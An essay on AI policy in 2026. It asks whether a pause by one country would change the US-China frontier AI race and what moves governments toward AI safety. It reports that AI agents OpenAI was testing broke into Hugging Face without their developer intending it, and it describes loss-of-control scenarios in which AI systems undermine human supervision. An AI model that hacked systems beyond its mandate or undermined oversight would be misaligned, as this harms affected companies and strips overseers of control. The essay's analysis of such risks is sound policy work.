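# Why governments might turn toward AI safety, and whether one country's pause would affect the AI race

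## The race, the states in it and the meaning of a pause

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. These systems write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them. A government can respond by racing to lead the technology, regulating it, funding safety research, or temporarily halting development, which is usually called a pause. A pause is unilateral when one state imposes it on its own territory without waiting for others, and joint when two or more states adopt it on condition that the others do the same.

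If Britain, Canada or the United Arab Emirates banned the training of frontier systems, would anything change in California or Beijing, and would the answer be different if the United States passed the same ban? Much of the public argument concerns only the American case. Vice President Vance has warned that if America pauses for the sake of safety, Americans could end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson, 2026). He assumes that the country pausing has a lead to lose. The United States has one, and China is close enough behind to take it, so both count as leading states. Britain, Canada and the Emirates are outside the lead, however rich they are, and the larger states in this group are usually called "middle powers".

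The case for pausing rests mostly on what later systems could do. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control. Either could in principle happen without the other, but law professors Arbel and Tokson connect them, calling it "extraordinarily reckless" to deploy a superintelligent system before anyone can reliably align it, that is, make its aims match human ones. If people lost control of AI on that scale, the harm would cross borders. Canadians would be exposed to an accident in California even if nobody in Canada trained AI systems, so states that aren't leading the race still have a stake in it.

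### Whether it is a race

*AI Race*, a GPT-4-era essay by Prasad and Welch that argues for American competition, separates definite races from indefinite ones. A definite race has a finish line, the winner keeps the prize, and it doesn't matter who was ahead halfway. An indefinite race has no finish line and the loser can recover, but position matters at every moment. Their example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, in which either side could respond to the other's battleships by building more. They consider AI an indefinite race and conclude that America can't safely pause, because if China drew level and its leaders expected the parity to be brief, they might see a brief chance to move on Taiwan.

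Arbel and Tokson also deny that there is a finish line, but they reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that methods spread from the leader to its followers (diffusion), so a lead is short and brings little advantage, and a country can adopt ordinary regulation and slow frontier work somewhat without losing much. The absence of a finish line therefore doesn't settle how much a country would lose by pausing. The two pairs disagree about how much damage a rival could do during a few months in the lead.

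Both essays qualify their arguments. Prasad and Welch would reconsider if existential safety concerns became overwhelming. Arbel and Tokson grant that superintelligence might bring enormous strategic advantages, and that an AI system able to improve itself could keep widening its owner's lead. But they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up. If they are wrong about that, the AI race has something like a finish line, and a leading state would lose far more by stopping before it. Neither essay estimates what Canada would lose by pausing.

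### Where the frontier is

The company Artificial Analysis scores AI models on an index that combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. When it published version 5 in late October, Anthropic and OpenAI were in the top five places (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then took first place by a point, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

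| System | Developer | Country | Score on version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | United States | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | United States | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | United States | 57 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | United States | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z AI | China | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 26 |

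The top of such a list goes out of date within weeks. In November PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* already had Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, at 65. The bottom row matters more for states outside the lead. Mistral appears to be the best-placed developer outside the two leading states, and its strongest model scores 26 on Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page, less than half of Gemini 4 Carbon's score. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, records the same number for version 5.0. He also warns against comparing scores across versions, because the tests change along with the models, and half the score does not mean half the capability. Still, the ordering is hard to dispute. In a July post by Artificial Analysis (2026), which used an older version of the index, all six developers above 50 were American or Chinese. The London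 policy institute Chatham House writes that the European Union "will not become a frontier AI leader".

Most of the evidence on how far Chinese developers are behind American ones concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. The best of these models are Chinese. Artificial Analysis put the best open-weight model 3 points behind the leader on the previous version of its index and 12 points behind on version 5. The 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot AI had promised its weights but not yet released them. Among models whose weights were already public, the gap was 26 points.

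The jump from 3 to 12 came with a change of version, so it reflects the tests more than the models. Private test sets or held-out answers now make up 60% of the index, which gives developers less opportunity to tune a model to the questions. Version 5 also gives more weight to long practical tasks (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*). The wider gap is probably partly because public tests overstated the Chinese models' ability and partly because those models are weaker at long tasks. The gap also varies by test. On one coding test in the index, which measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's changes, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 25.7%.

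A gap in points doesn't show how many months behind China is, which a government would want to know before pausing. Arbel and Tokson give one dated interval. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the approach four months later with R1. Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, offers a rougher but more recent comparison. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Arena's ranking for late November, in which American models held the first ten places. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, came 22nd with 1,488 points against the leader's 1,527. On the usual formula for such ratings, voters would still prefer Kimi K3 to the leader about 44% of the time. Kimi K3 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released at the end of May, and that suggests a lag of about half a year. But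 votes reflect taste as well as capability, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 ranked above both, so this evidence hardly supports an estimate more precise than "some months behind".

### Where the computing power is

Training a frontier system takes very many specialised chips, which are spread even less evenly across countries than the models are. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, leaving about 18% for all other countries. Epoch AI's earlier count of chip clusters, from May 2025, put the United States' share at about three-quarters and China's at 15%, with marginal shares for Germany, Japan and France.

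China's position is weaker than one would expect from its models. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the world's largest. It also expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026. Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 processors had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

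The United States and China have nearly all of the estimated computing power for frontier training, according to a chart by Poleg based on Epoch AI's database of notable models. Forecasts are broadly similar. In the scenario in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, China has around 15% of global computing power in 2031, Europe has 5% and other countries outside the United States have 11%, which would leave the United States with a little under 70%.

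A ban's reach depends on who owns AI companies and data centres as well as where they are. Epoch AI calculates from chip purchases that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of the capacity outside the two leading states belongs to American firms or serves them. The Emirates are the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme, and Chatham House describes them as dependent on American technology but valued for their capital and energy. In Britain, Google owns DeepMind, a British company that it bought in 2014 and that still has its headquarters in London. A British ban might reach some of the researchers behind Gemini, if the law were drafted to cover their work, but Google could then move that work abroad.

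A few states that aren't leading in AI also control an input that the leaders can't easily replace. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Control over such an input gives a government influence over AI training in other countries, which a ban on training at home would not.

### What a pause would stop

At least four quite different policies go by the name of a pause, and an argument against one of them often misses the others.

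The best-known kind of pause is a ban on training above a threshold. The signatories of the 2023 open letter that Prasad and Welch quote asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. A capability threshold is hard to write into law, since nobody knows exactly how capable a system will be until someone has trained it. A regulator would more likely limit the computation used in a training run, which a developer can estimate in advance. Such a limit stops the largest new runs but allows smaller runs, research into better methods and the use of existing models to continue. As methods improve, developers get more capability from the same computation, so a fixed limit becomes less restrictive over time. It would also miss gains like o1's, which depended partly on extra computation when the model answers. Most chips would stay in use,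 because Epoch AI judges that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the frontier laboratories. A ban would therefore cost the wider economy less than it might seem, and plenty of hardware would be available when it ended.

Delaying one training run is a much smaller step. A developer, or a government inspecting it, holds back a single model until some safeguard is in place, while rivals and the developer's other work continue. First place on the index passed from Anthropic to Google and back within weeks, so a delay at either company would probably not hold the frontier back for long. It might still prevent an accident with the delayed model, which is a good reason for it but has little to do with the race between states.

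A moratorium only on superintelligence would leave today's products and probably their next few successors alone, so its economic cost now is low. Its effect depends almost entirely on what lawmakers forbid. If they forbid only superintelligence itself, the moratorium stops nothing until a developer is about to build it, and by then it may be too late to check. If they also forbid the research most likely to lead to it, such as work on systems that improve themselves, the moratorium begins to resemble a training ban.

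A limit on new data centres restricts growth in computing capacity. Existing chips would keep running, including for training, and the frontier laboratories could rent a larger share of them, so the limit would take a while to constrain those laboratories. It would also hold back computing unrelated to frontier AI. But a Gulf state that hosts American computing capacity could inconvenience American AI developers by imposing this limit. It could hardly do so by banning training runs, because nobody was planning to carry them out there.

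Some restrictions apply only to a model's release. Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders first, and OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, but both companies had already trained the models. These limits can reduce misuse by outsiders, but they do little about a system that escapes control inside the company that made it. Of all these policies, the threshold ban comes closest to a full unilateral pause, which would halt frontier development on a state's territory.

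### Three claims about restraint by one country

The hope that one government could make the world safer from advanced AI depends on claims that are easy to accept together, but each needs its own evidence.

A state with resources could put its money and talent into safety instead of into catching up. It plainly has the means, but it is less clear whether it would want to. Chatham House sets out four courses for middle powers: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, pool resources with similar states, or hedge by buying from several suppliers. All four aim at access, independence or bargaining power.

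Another claim is that a pause by a country that isn't leading the race would change little. This seems almost obvious given where the models and chips are, because a government can't stop training outside its territory. But the claim would be wrong if other governments followed the example or if the pause came with pressure on a chokepoint. An American ban would be different because it would cover the country with most of the world's AI chips and the developers at the top of the index. Its effect on the race would depend on how long China took to catch up and whether China kept going.

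Finally, national security institutions could move a state toward AI safety. Their work includes planning for unlikely disasters, and heads of government listen to them. They might equally push a state away from it. Pete Hegseth, the American Secretary of Defense, has ordered the use of AI in a variety of military systems and said that the country must accept the risks of imperfect alignment, because he thinks the risks of moving too slowly are greater.

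## What moves a government toward AI safety

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments act on some dangers and leave others alone for years. He described three mostly independent processes. Officials and the public come to see a condition as a problem. Specialists work out proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them. Elections, public mood and organised groups change what politicians are willing to do. Policy changes when someone connects a ready proposal to a pressing problem while politicians are receptive. Kingdon called that opportunity a policy window and thought most windows close quickly.

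For example, Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. The accident made legislation urgent, but much of the law's content came from older bills.

A harmful incident or a warning from scientists can persuade a government that AI poses a problem. Campaigners supply proposals and put pressure on politicians, and voters can replace politicians who won't listen. A rival country's behaviour can push policy in opposite directions, depending on whether it leads the government to see AI itself or falling behind as the danger.

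### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and wants AI development to slow down, thinks the Hugging Face hacks and one researcher's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action.

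That is an advocate's judgement, and the dates support only part of it. The US government had begun to act before the breach. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) attributes the order to the models' cybersecurity risks. Early that month Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were already circulating a draft AI law in the House of Representatives. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described it as one of a growing number of frameworks. The two introduced their FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That was within two weeks of the breach, which is too little time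 to write a bill of that kind. The breach probably helped existing proposals advance, much as the Exxon Valdez spill did.

The Hugging Face incident suited politics better than most AI risks do because it had a date, a victim, and a company, OpenAI, that had to explain it. It also gave legislators, who had mostly heard predictions, a real case of AI systems doing something their developer had not intended. Crowell & Moring, a law firm with no obvious stake in the safety debate, thinks breaches by AI agents helped prompt a wave of state laws. But most people could ignore the incident. One of the larger shocks Wiblin imagines is an incident that interrupts services ordinary people use.

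The White House responded in private, calling in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in early August to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. An incident can therefore lead a government to work more closely with its largest developers without giving the public any rules to enforce.

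### Warnings from people who build the systems

Scientists' warnings are easier to dismiss than incidents, because an official who dislikes a warning can usually find another expert who disagrees with it. Warnings from employees are harder to dismiss, because employees have seen the systems and often risk their careers by speaking. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies not to punish staff who raised safety concerns. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation Wiblin mentions, left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans.

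Protection for such employees has since become one of the easier proposals to support. Wiblin sees signs of very large majorities for it in Congress. Scott Wiener, newly elected to the House, includes it in his programme, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). To support it, legislators need only believe that insiders might know something important, not that any particular warning is right. This may be why the proposal has gained more support than the warnings themselves.

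Leaders of AI companies have warned about the technology too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports. He still invited some of the people giving those warnings to the White House in September.

### What voters want, and how much they want it

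When pollsters ask Americans to choose between AI safety and speed, they choose safety by a wide margin. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 76% said safety was their top priority for AI and 12% said innovation. Republicans chose safety by 73% to 18%. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Quinnipiac's analyst Tim Malloy paraphrased the alternatives as a candidate who would "slow it down a bit" and one who was "more go, go, go", according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). If the actual question was worded like his paraphrase, it made caution easy to choose.

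Public demand for AI regulation predates the breach. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% of respondents said that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. According to the centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it put its main AI questions to a sample of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and a second sample of 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. The 65% probably comes from one of these surveys, and neither could have picked up much reaction to the breach, which happened in mid-July.

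Poll answers about AI and human extinction vary a great deal with the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% rated the risk of human extinction as high, according to The Pulse of NH. Both results may be accurate, since people can be concerned about extinction without thinking it likely. Far more people in the October poll saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%), so a politician who wants to limit AI has more to gain from talking about hackers than about superintelligence.

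These majorities also put less pressure on governments than their size suggests, because most voters care more about other things. An incumbent loses little by ignoring an opinion that 76% hold if few people base their vote on it. Only 16% named AI as a policy priority in a September survey by the polling project Navigator Research, although Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, points out that the share had more than doubled since December.

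Data centres are different, since people may have to live near one. In early September, the New York Times and Siena University asked 1,503 likely voters whether they supported or opposed building data centres for AI in the United States. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that 61% opposed it and 34% supported it. Trump voters were almost evenly split, with 49% in favour. WSHU reports that in a Quinnipiac poll, 55% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community. The usual complaints are about water, electricity and noise, and hardly any are about whether people can control the AI systems inside.

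In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*). Hiscott and Hendrycks call AI's effect on the congressional races unclear, even though their newsletter belongs to the Center for AI Safety, which would have reason to claim the result as a win for its cause. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important source of the backlash.

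Local ballot measures are better evidence because voters decide each one separately from other issues. Voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. So the election produced binding limits on something AI companies need, although voters mostly supported them for reasons other than AI safety.

### Campaigners, donors and lobbyists

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy during the year. Leading the Future, funded partly by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, opposes strict rules for the AI industry. Public First supports stricter guardrails and has ties to Anthropic. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the two networks fought mainly in the primaries and largely stayed out of the general election. However, a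 newer group linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

Republicans lost nearly everywhere in the 2026 midterms, including most of those backed by AI super PACs (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the super PACs' losses a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Tomorrow Together, a committee that favours regulation, won all six of its races, which is impressive only if some of those races were close. Neither result is strong evidence of how many votes AI policy changed, but candidates may still draw a lesson from them. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that anger about data centres had helped the Democrats and that pro-industry money had achieved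 little. Whether or not this is true, a legislator who believes it will be less afraid of the industry's money at the next election.

Lobbying has been more effective away from elections. The industry's main aim has been preemption, a federal law that stops states from making their own AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. But that December Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The figure rests on the association's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast notes, but it gives a treasury a dollar estimate to weigh against risks that nobody can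 put a dollar value on.

In Utah, White House pressure was enough to stop a fairly mild AI safety bill, despite alarm about AI and electoral support, at least for the bill's sponsor. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator and former Google employee, proposed that large frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee passed his bill without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He intends to bring the bill back.

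### The rival

Trump rejected AI guardrails outright in September. In *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026), Axios reported his view that presidential judgement would be enough. TechRadar reports that he opposes guardrails because he believes they would hamper the US in its race with China. This is the most common way to invoke a rival in the AI debate, and the argument can be made without evidence of how much a particular rule would slow anyone down. The same argument about China can be made against a duty to report incidents and a ban on training, although the two would have very different effects on an American lead.

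Fear of China has also led to limits, though on what others may do with American technology. In late October, reports about a Nvidia customer in Singapore revived allegations that restricted chips were reaching China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent computing power on such chips abroad. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding further chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. The department may already have been preparing its rule, but the binding rule came within three weeks of a scandal about a rival, while the July breach had led to no federal law by December.

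The same administration had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after the company lobbied for months. So rivalry with China doesn't override commercial interests as reliably as speeches about the race suggest. It tends to determine policy when commercial interests favor the same decision.

Rivalry can support safety more directly. Wiblin argues that China may be able to steal the trained parameters of American models, and that Congress could forbid companies to train more powerful models until they secure the ones they have. A legislator who cares only about competing with China could vote for this rule, which would slow frontier development until the companies complied.

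### What changed in Washington

Official language changed most. On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord commits the companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for the whole arrangement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, including a promise that models will "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The July breach very probably prompted that clause.

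Nobody can enforce the Accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", and the document says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text appoints no common auditor and sets no single method of testing, so each company can choose who examines it and how. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists several attendees who didn't sign, including Microsoft's chief executive.

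An agreement like this can make further government action more or less likely. It gives journalists and legislators a public promise to hold the companies to, and the FRONTIER Act contains many of the same measures, so it is awkward for a signatory to call them unworkable. But Kingdon also observed that windows for policy change close when the people involved feel they have dealt with the problem. A voluntary accord is an easy way to create that feeling, and the White House has not said what would happen if a company broke it.

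On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the change as the start of a new era. According to the order's text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new name applies to everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so even a chatbot that books appointments now counts as super intelligence in a federal memo. This use of the term has nothing to do with superintelligence in the usual sense, and it could make a law against that kind of superintelligence harder to explain.

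Government institutions changed a little. The June order lets the government examine frontier models before release if developers agree. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, with 120 days to report on risks and opportunities. House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate AI failures quickly and advise Congress on them. It has more than two dozen members, according to Lau and colleagues. None of these changes allows the government to stop a training run, but they might help it reach a considered response to the next incident sooner.

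Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* on 2 December that Congress still had no comprehensive AI legislation. The states have acted instead. Crowell & Moring describe state laws that require transparency plans and reports of critical incidents, as well as safety audits in Illinois and a process for validating AI auditors in California. Developers that break these laws may face penalties, but the laws don't prevent them from building new models.

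The election has already changed the federal bill. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws and make the federal rules a minimum. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte, her Republican partner, had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. An election can therefore strengthen a proposal before the winners take their seats, though this bill may lose its Republican sponsor as a result.

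### Britain

Britain acted on AI safety before the United States did, without an accident to prompt it. In the spring of 2023, after the open letter that asked for a pause, leading scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a summit, which was held at Bletchley Park in November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration there that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain also founded the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to test frontier models. Expert warnings were enough because Sunak wanted Britain to take a leading role, and the summit and institute took nothing away from British companies.

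Legislation has not followed. The institute still tests models only when their developers agree. In January 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, complained that the government had promised binding regulation in July 2024 and had since produced neither a consultation nor a draft.

He was speaking in a House of Lords debate on 29 January, in which Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. It was the second Lords debate on the subject within a month. Hunt thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its help. More than 100 MPs and peers from different parties support the group's campaign.

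In Hansard (2026), Hunt argued that no AI company can be expected to stop alone, because each feels compelled to go faster when its competitors do. He argued that states are in a better position because no state gains from losing control of its own infrastructure or weapons. He pointed out that governments had agreed nuclear reductions in the Cold War and a ban on chemical weapons in the 1990s. He also recalled the Warnock committee on human fertilisation, which proposed a 14-day limit on embryo experiments when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. The limit became a standard that other countries followed, and Hunt thought Britain could do the same for AI.

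The comparison is imperfect because an embryo reaches its fourteenth day on a known date, while nobody has an equally clear measure of when a system becomes superintelligent. Other countries also did not expect to gain power over Britain by letting embryos grow longer. But Hunt was right that it is easier to agree on a limit before anyone has invested in crossing it.

Several peers who shared his fears rejected a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought one highly desirable but impossible while Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute and concluded that nobody could enforce one. He wanted the government to consider legally requiring companies to submit their models for testing, which it could do without waiting for the US or China.

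Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, objected that a one-sided moratorium would restrain Britain while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on, but Hunt had proposed an international one. Markham also argued that superintelligence would need far fewer resources than nuclear weapons and would be easier to hide. If he is right, an international agreement would fail as well. For now, the concentration of computing power in the United States and China weakens this argument, and a group like al-Qaeda would struggle to hide a data centre large enough to train a frontier system. His argument would be much stronger if better methods eventually let a small group train such a system on ordinary hardware.

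Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, answered that Britain regulates most AI at the point of use, through existing regulators, and that the institute had tested more than 30 models. She would not speculate about new laws. She said Britain's ambition was to be "a global leader in the development and deployment of AI", and that this would keep the country safest. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, took this as a dismissal of the moratorium. That is a fair reading, although she never argued against a moratorium directly. She mentioned £15 million for research on alignment and over £500 million for a unit that helps British AI companies grow. These sums suggest more enthusiasm for growth than for safety, but they don't measure the whole balance between the two, because the smaller one leaves out the institute's own budget.

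Her argument has some merit. A country with skilled researchers and good relations with developers learns about dangers sooner, and a government that threatened those developers might lose the voluntary access its institute depends on. Leadership in AI can also protect against ordinary threats, such as a hostile state with better hacking tools. It offers much less protection against an American or Chinese company losing control of a system, because Britain would be exposed to that however competitive its own firms were. The minister treated strength in AI as an answer to both dangers, but Hunt was asking mainly about loss of control.

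### Whether alarm has produced a binding limit

No government appears to have a law that forbids its developers from training or running frontier systems beyond some point. Voters and governments have adopted similar binding rules, but for other reasons or with other targets. Local restrictions on data centres come from worries about water and electricity bills. Export controls limit China. American state laws require developers to disclose information but let them decide whether to proceed.

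The European Union's AI Act goes further than these. It requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can restrict a model in the European market or have it withdrawn, though the act doesn't stop anyone from training that model in California. The Commission proposed the act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as a law on the safety of AI products, so alarm about frontier AI did not create it. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Alarm may more often become law this way, since adding rules to a bill already under negotiation takes far less political effort than passing a new one.

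In the United States, the remaining obstacle is largely a lack of votes. If every Democrat in the new Congress supported a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster, the Senate's usual means of blocking legislation. Overriding a presidential veto would require eleven Republican senators and 31 Republicans in the House. Wiblin doubts that such a majority exists for rules strong enough to matter. He expects that creating one would take another demonstration at least as shocking as the last, and he urges people to draft good laws now.

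Two of the bills a frightened Congress could pass differ greatly in scope. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". That power would apply to one company at a time, and officials would have to recognise the danger in time to use it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was in place to protect the public. This would be a unilateral pause by a leading state, so the sponsors would have to persuade their colleagues that China would not simply overtake the United States.

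## How national security institutions assess catastrophic AI risk

A senator who wanted to know whether China would overtake the United States during a pause in American AI development would probably ask the intelligence agencies. They have secret information about Chinese laboratories, and governments already rely on security officials to compare dangers as different as terrorism and pandemics. These officials assess every danger using roughly the same procedure, which suits floods and bombs better than AI systems that escape human control.

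### How Britain scores a risk

Britain is a useful example because it publishes much of its method for assessing risks. Its National Security Risk Assessment is classified, but the government releases a public version, the National Risk Register. The 2023 edition explains how officials score risks.

They start with a "reasonable worst case", which is roughly the worst form of an event that experts find plausible. It excludes versions so improbable that preparing for them would waste money. The register's pandemic scenario was a respiratory disease that made half the population ill and killed 2.5% of those who fell ill, or about 840,000 people. The scores apply to this scenario, not to pandemics in general.

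Officials then estimate how likely the scenario is. For accidents and natural hazards, they look five years ahead and use past records, models and expert judgement. For attacks, they look two years ahead and consider whether anyone wants to carry out the attack, whether that group is able to, and how well defended the target is. They score the likelihood from one (below 0.2%) to five (above 25%). The pandemic scored four, meaning a likelihood between 5% and 25%.

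Officials score impact separately, from one to five, based on factors including deaths, injuries, economic losses, interrupted services and environmental damage. More than 1,000 deaths is enough for the top score on fatalities. The pandemic scored five overall. Ministers can use a grid of likelihood and impact scores to compare the pandemic with a failure of the electricity network or an attack on a crowd.

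A lead department then takes charge of the risk and has to reduce it where possible and plan for what remains. This easily overlooked step gives someone the job of arguing for the budget and makes clear who is to blame if the plan fails.

The method can fail even for a familiar danger. In 2024 the official inquiry into Covid-19 concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had relied on a single scenario, influenza, and had thought more about coping with mass illness than about preventing it. The inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios.

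### Where loss of control strains the method

The 2023 register described AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually weakens a country. The grid excludes chronic risks, so the public version had no scenario or score for AI. The classified version may contain a scenario, but an official would have trouble with nearly every step of writing one.

A loss-of-control scenario is hard to choose. A briefing from the House of Lords Library distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In passive loss, people stop supervising AI systems because the decisions are too fast or complex, or because competitors have stopped too. In active loss, the systems undermine supervision. Passive loss might have no identifiable beginning, and active loss could mean an agent that disables a hospital's computers for a day or a superintelligence that kills everyone. The existing plan for cyberattacks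 covers most of the hospital scenario. Only prevention is worth discussing for the extinction scenario, because nobody would be left to carry out an emergency plan.

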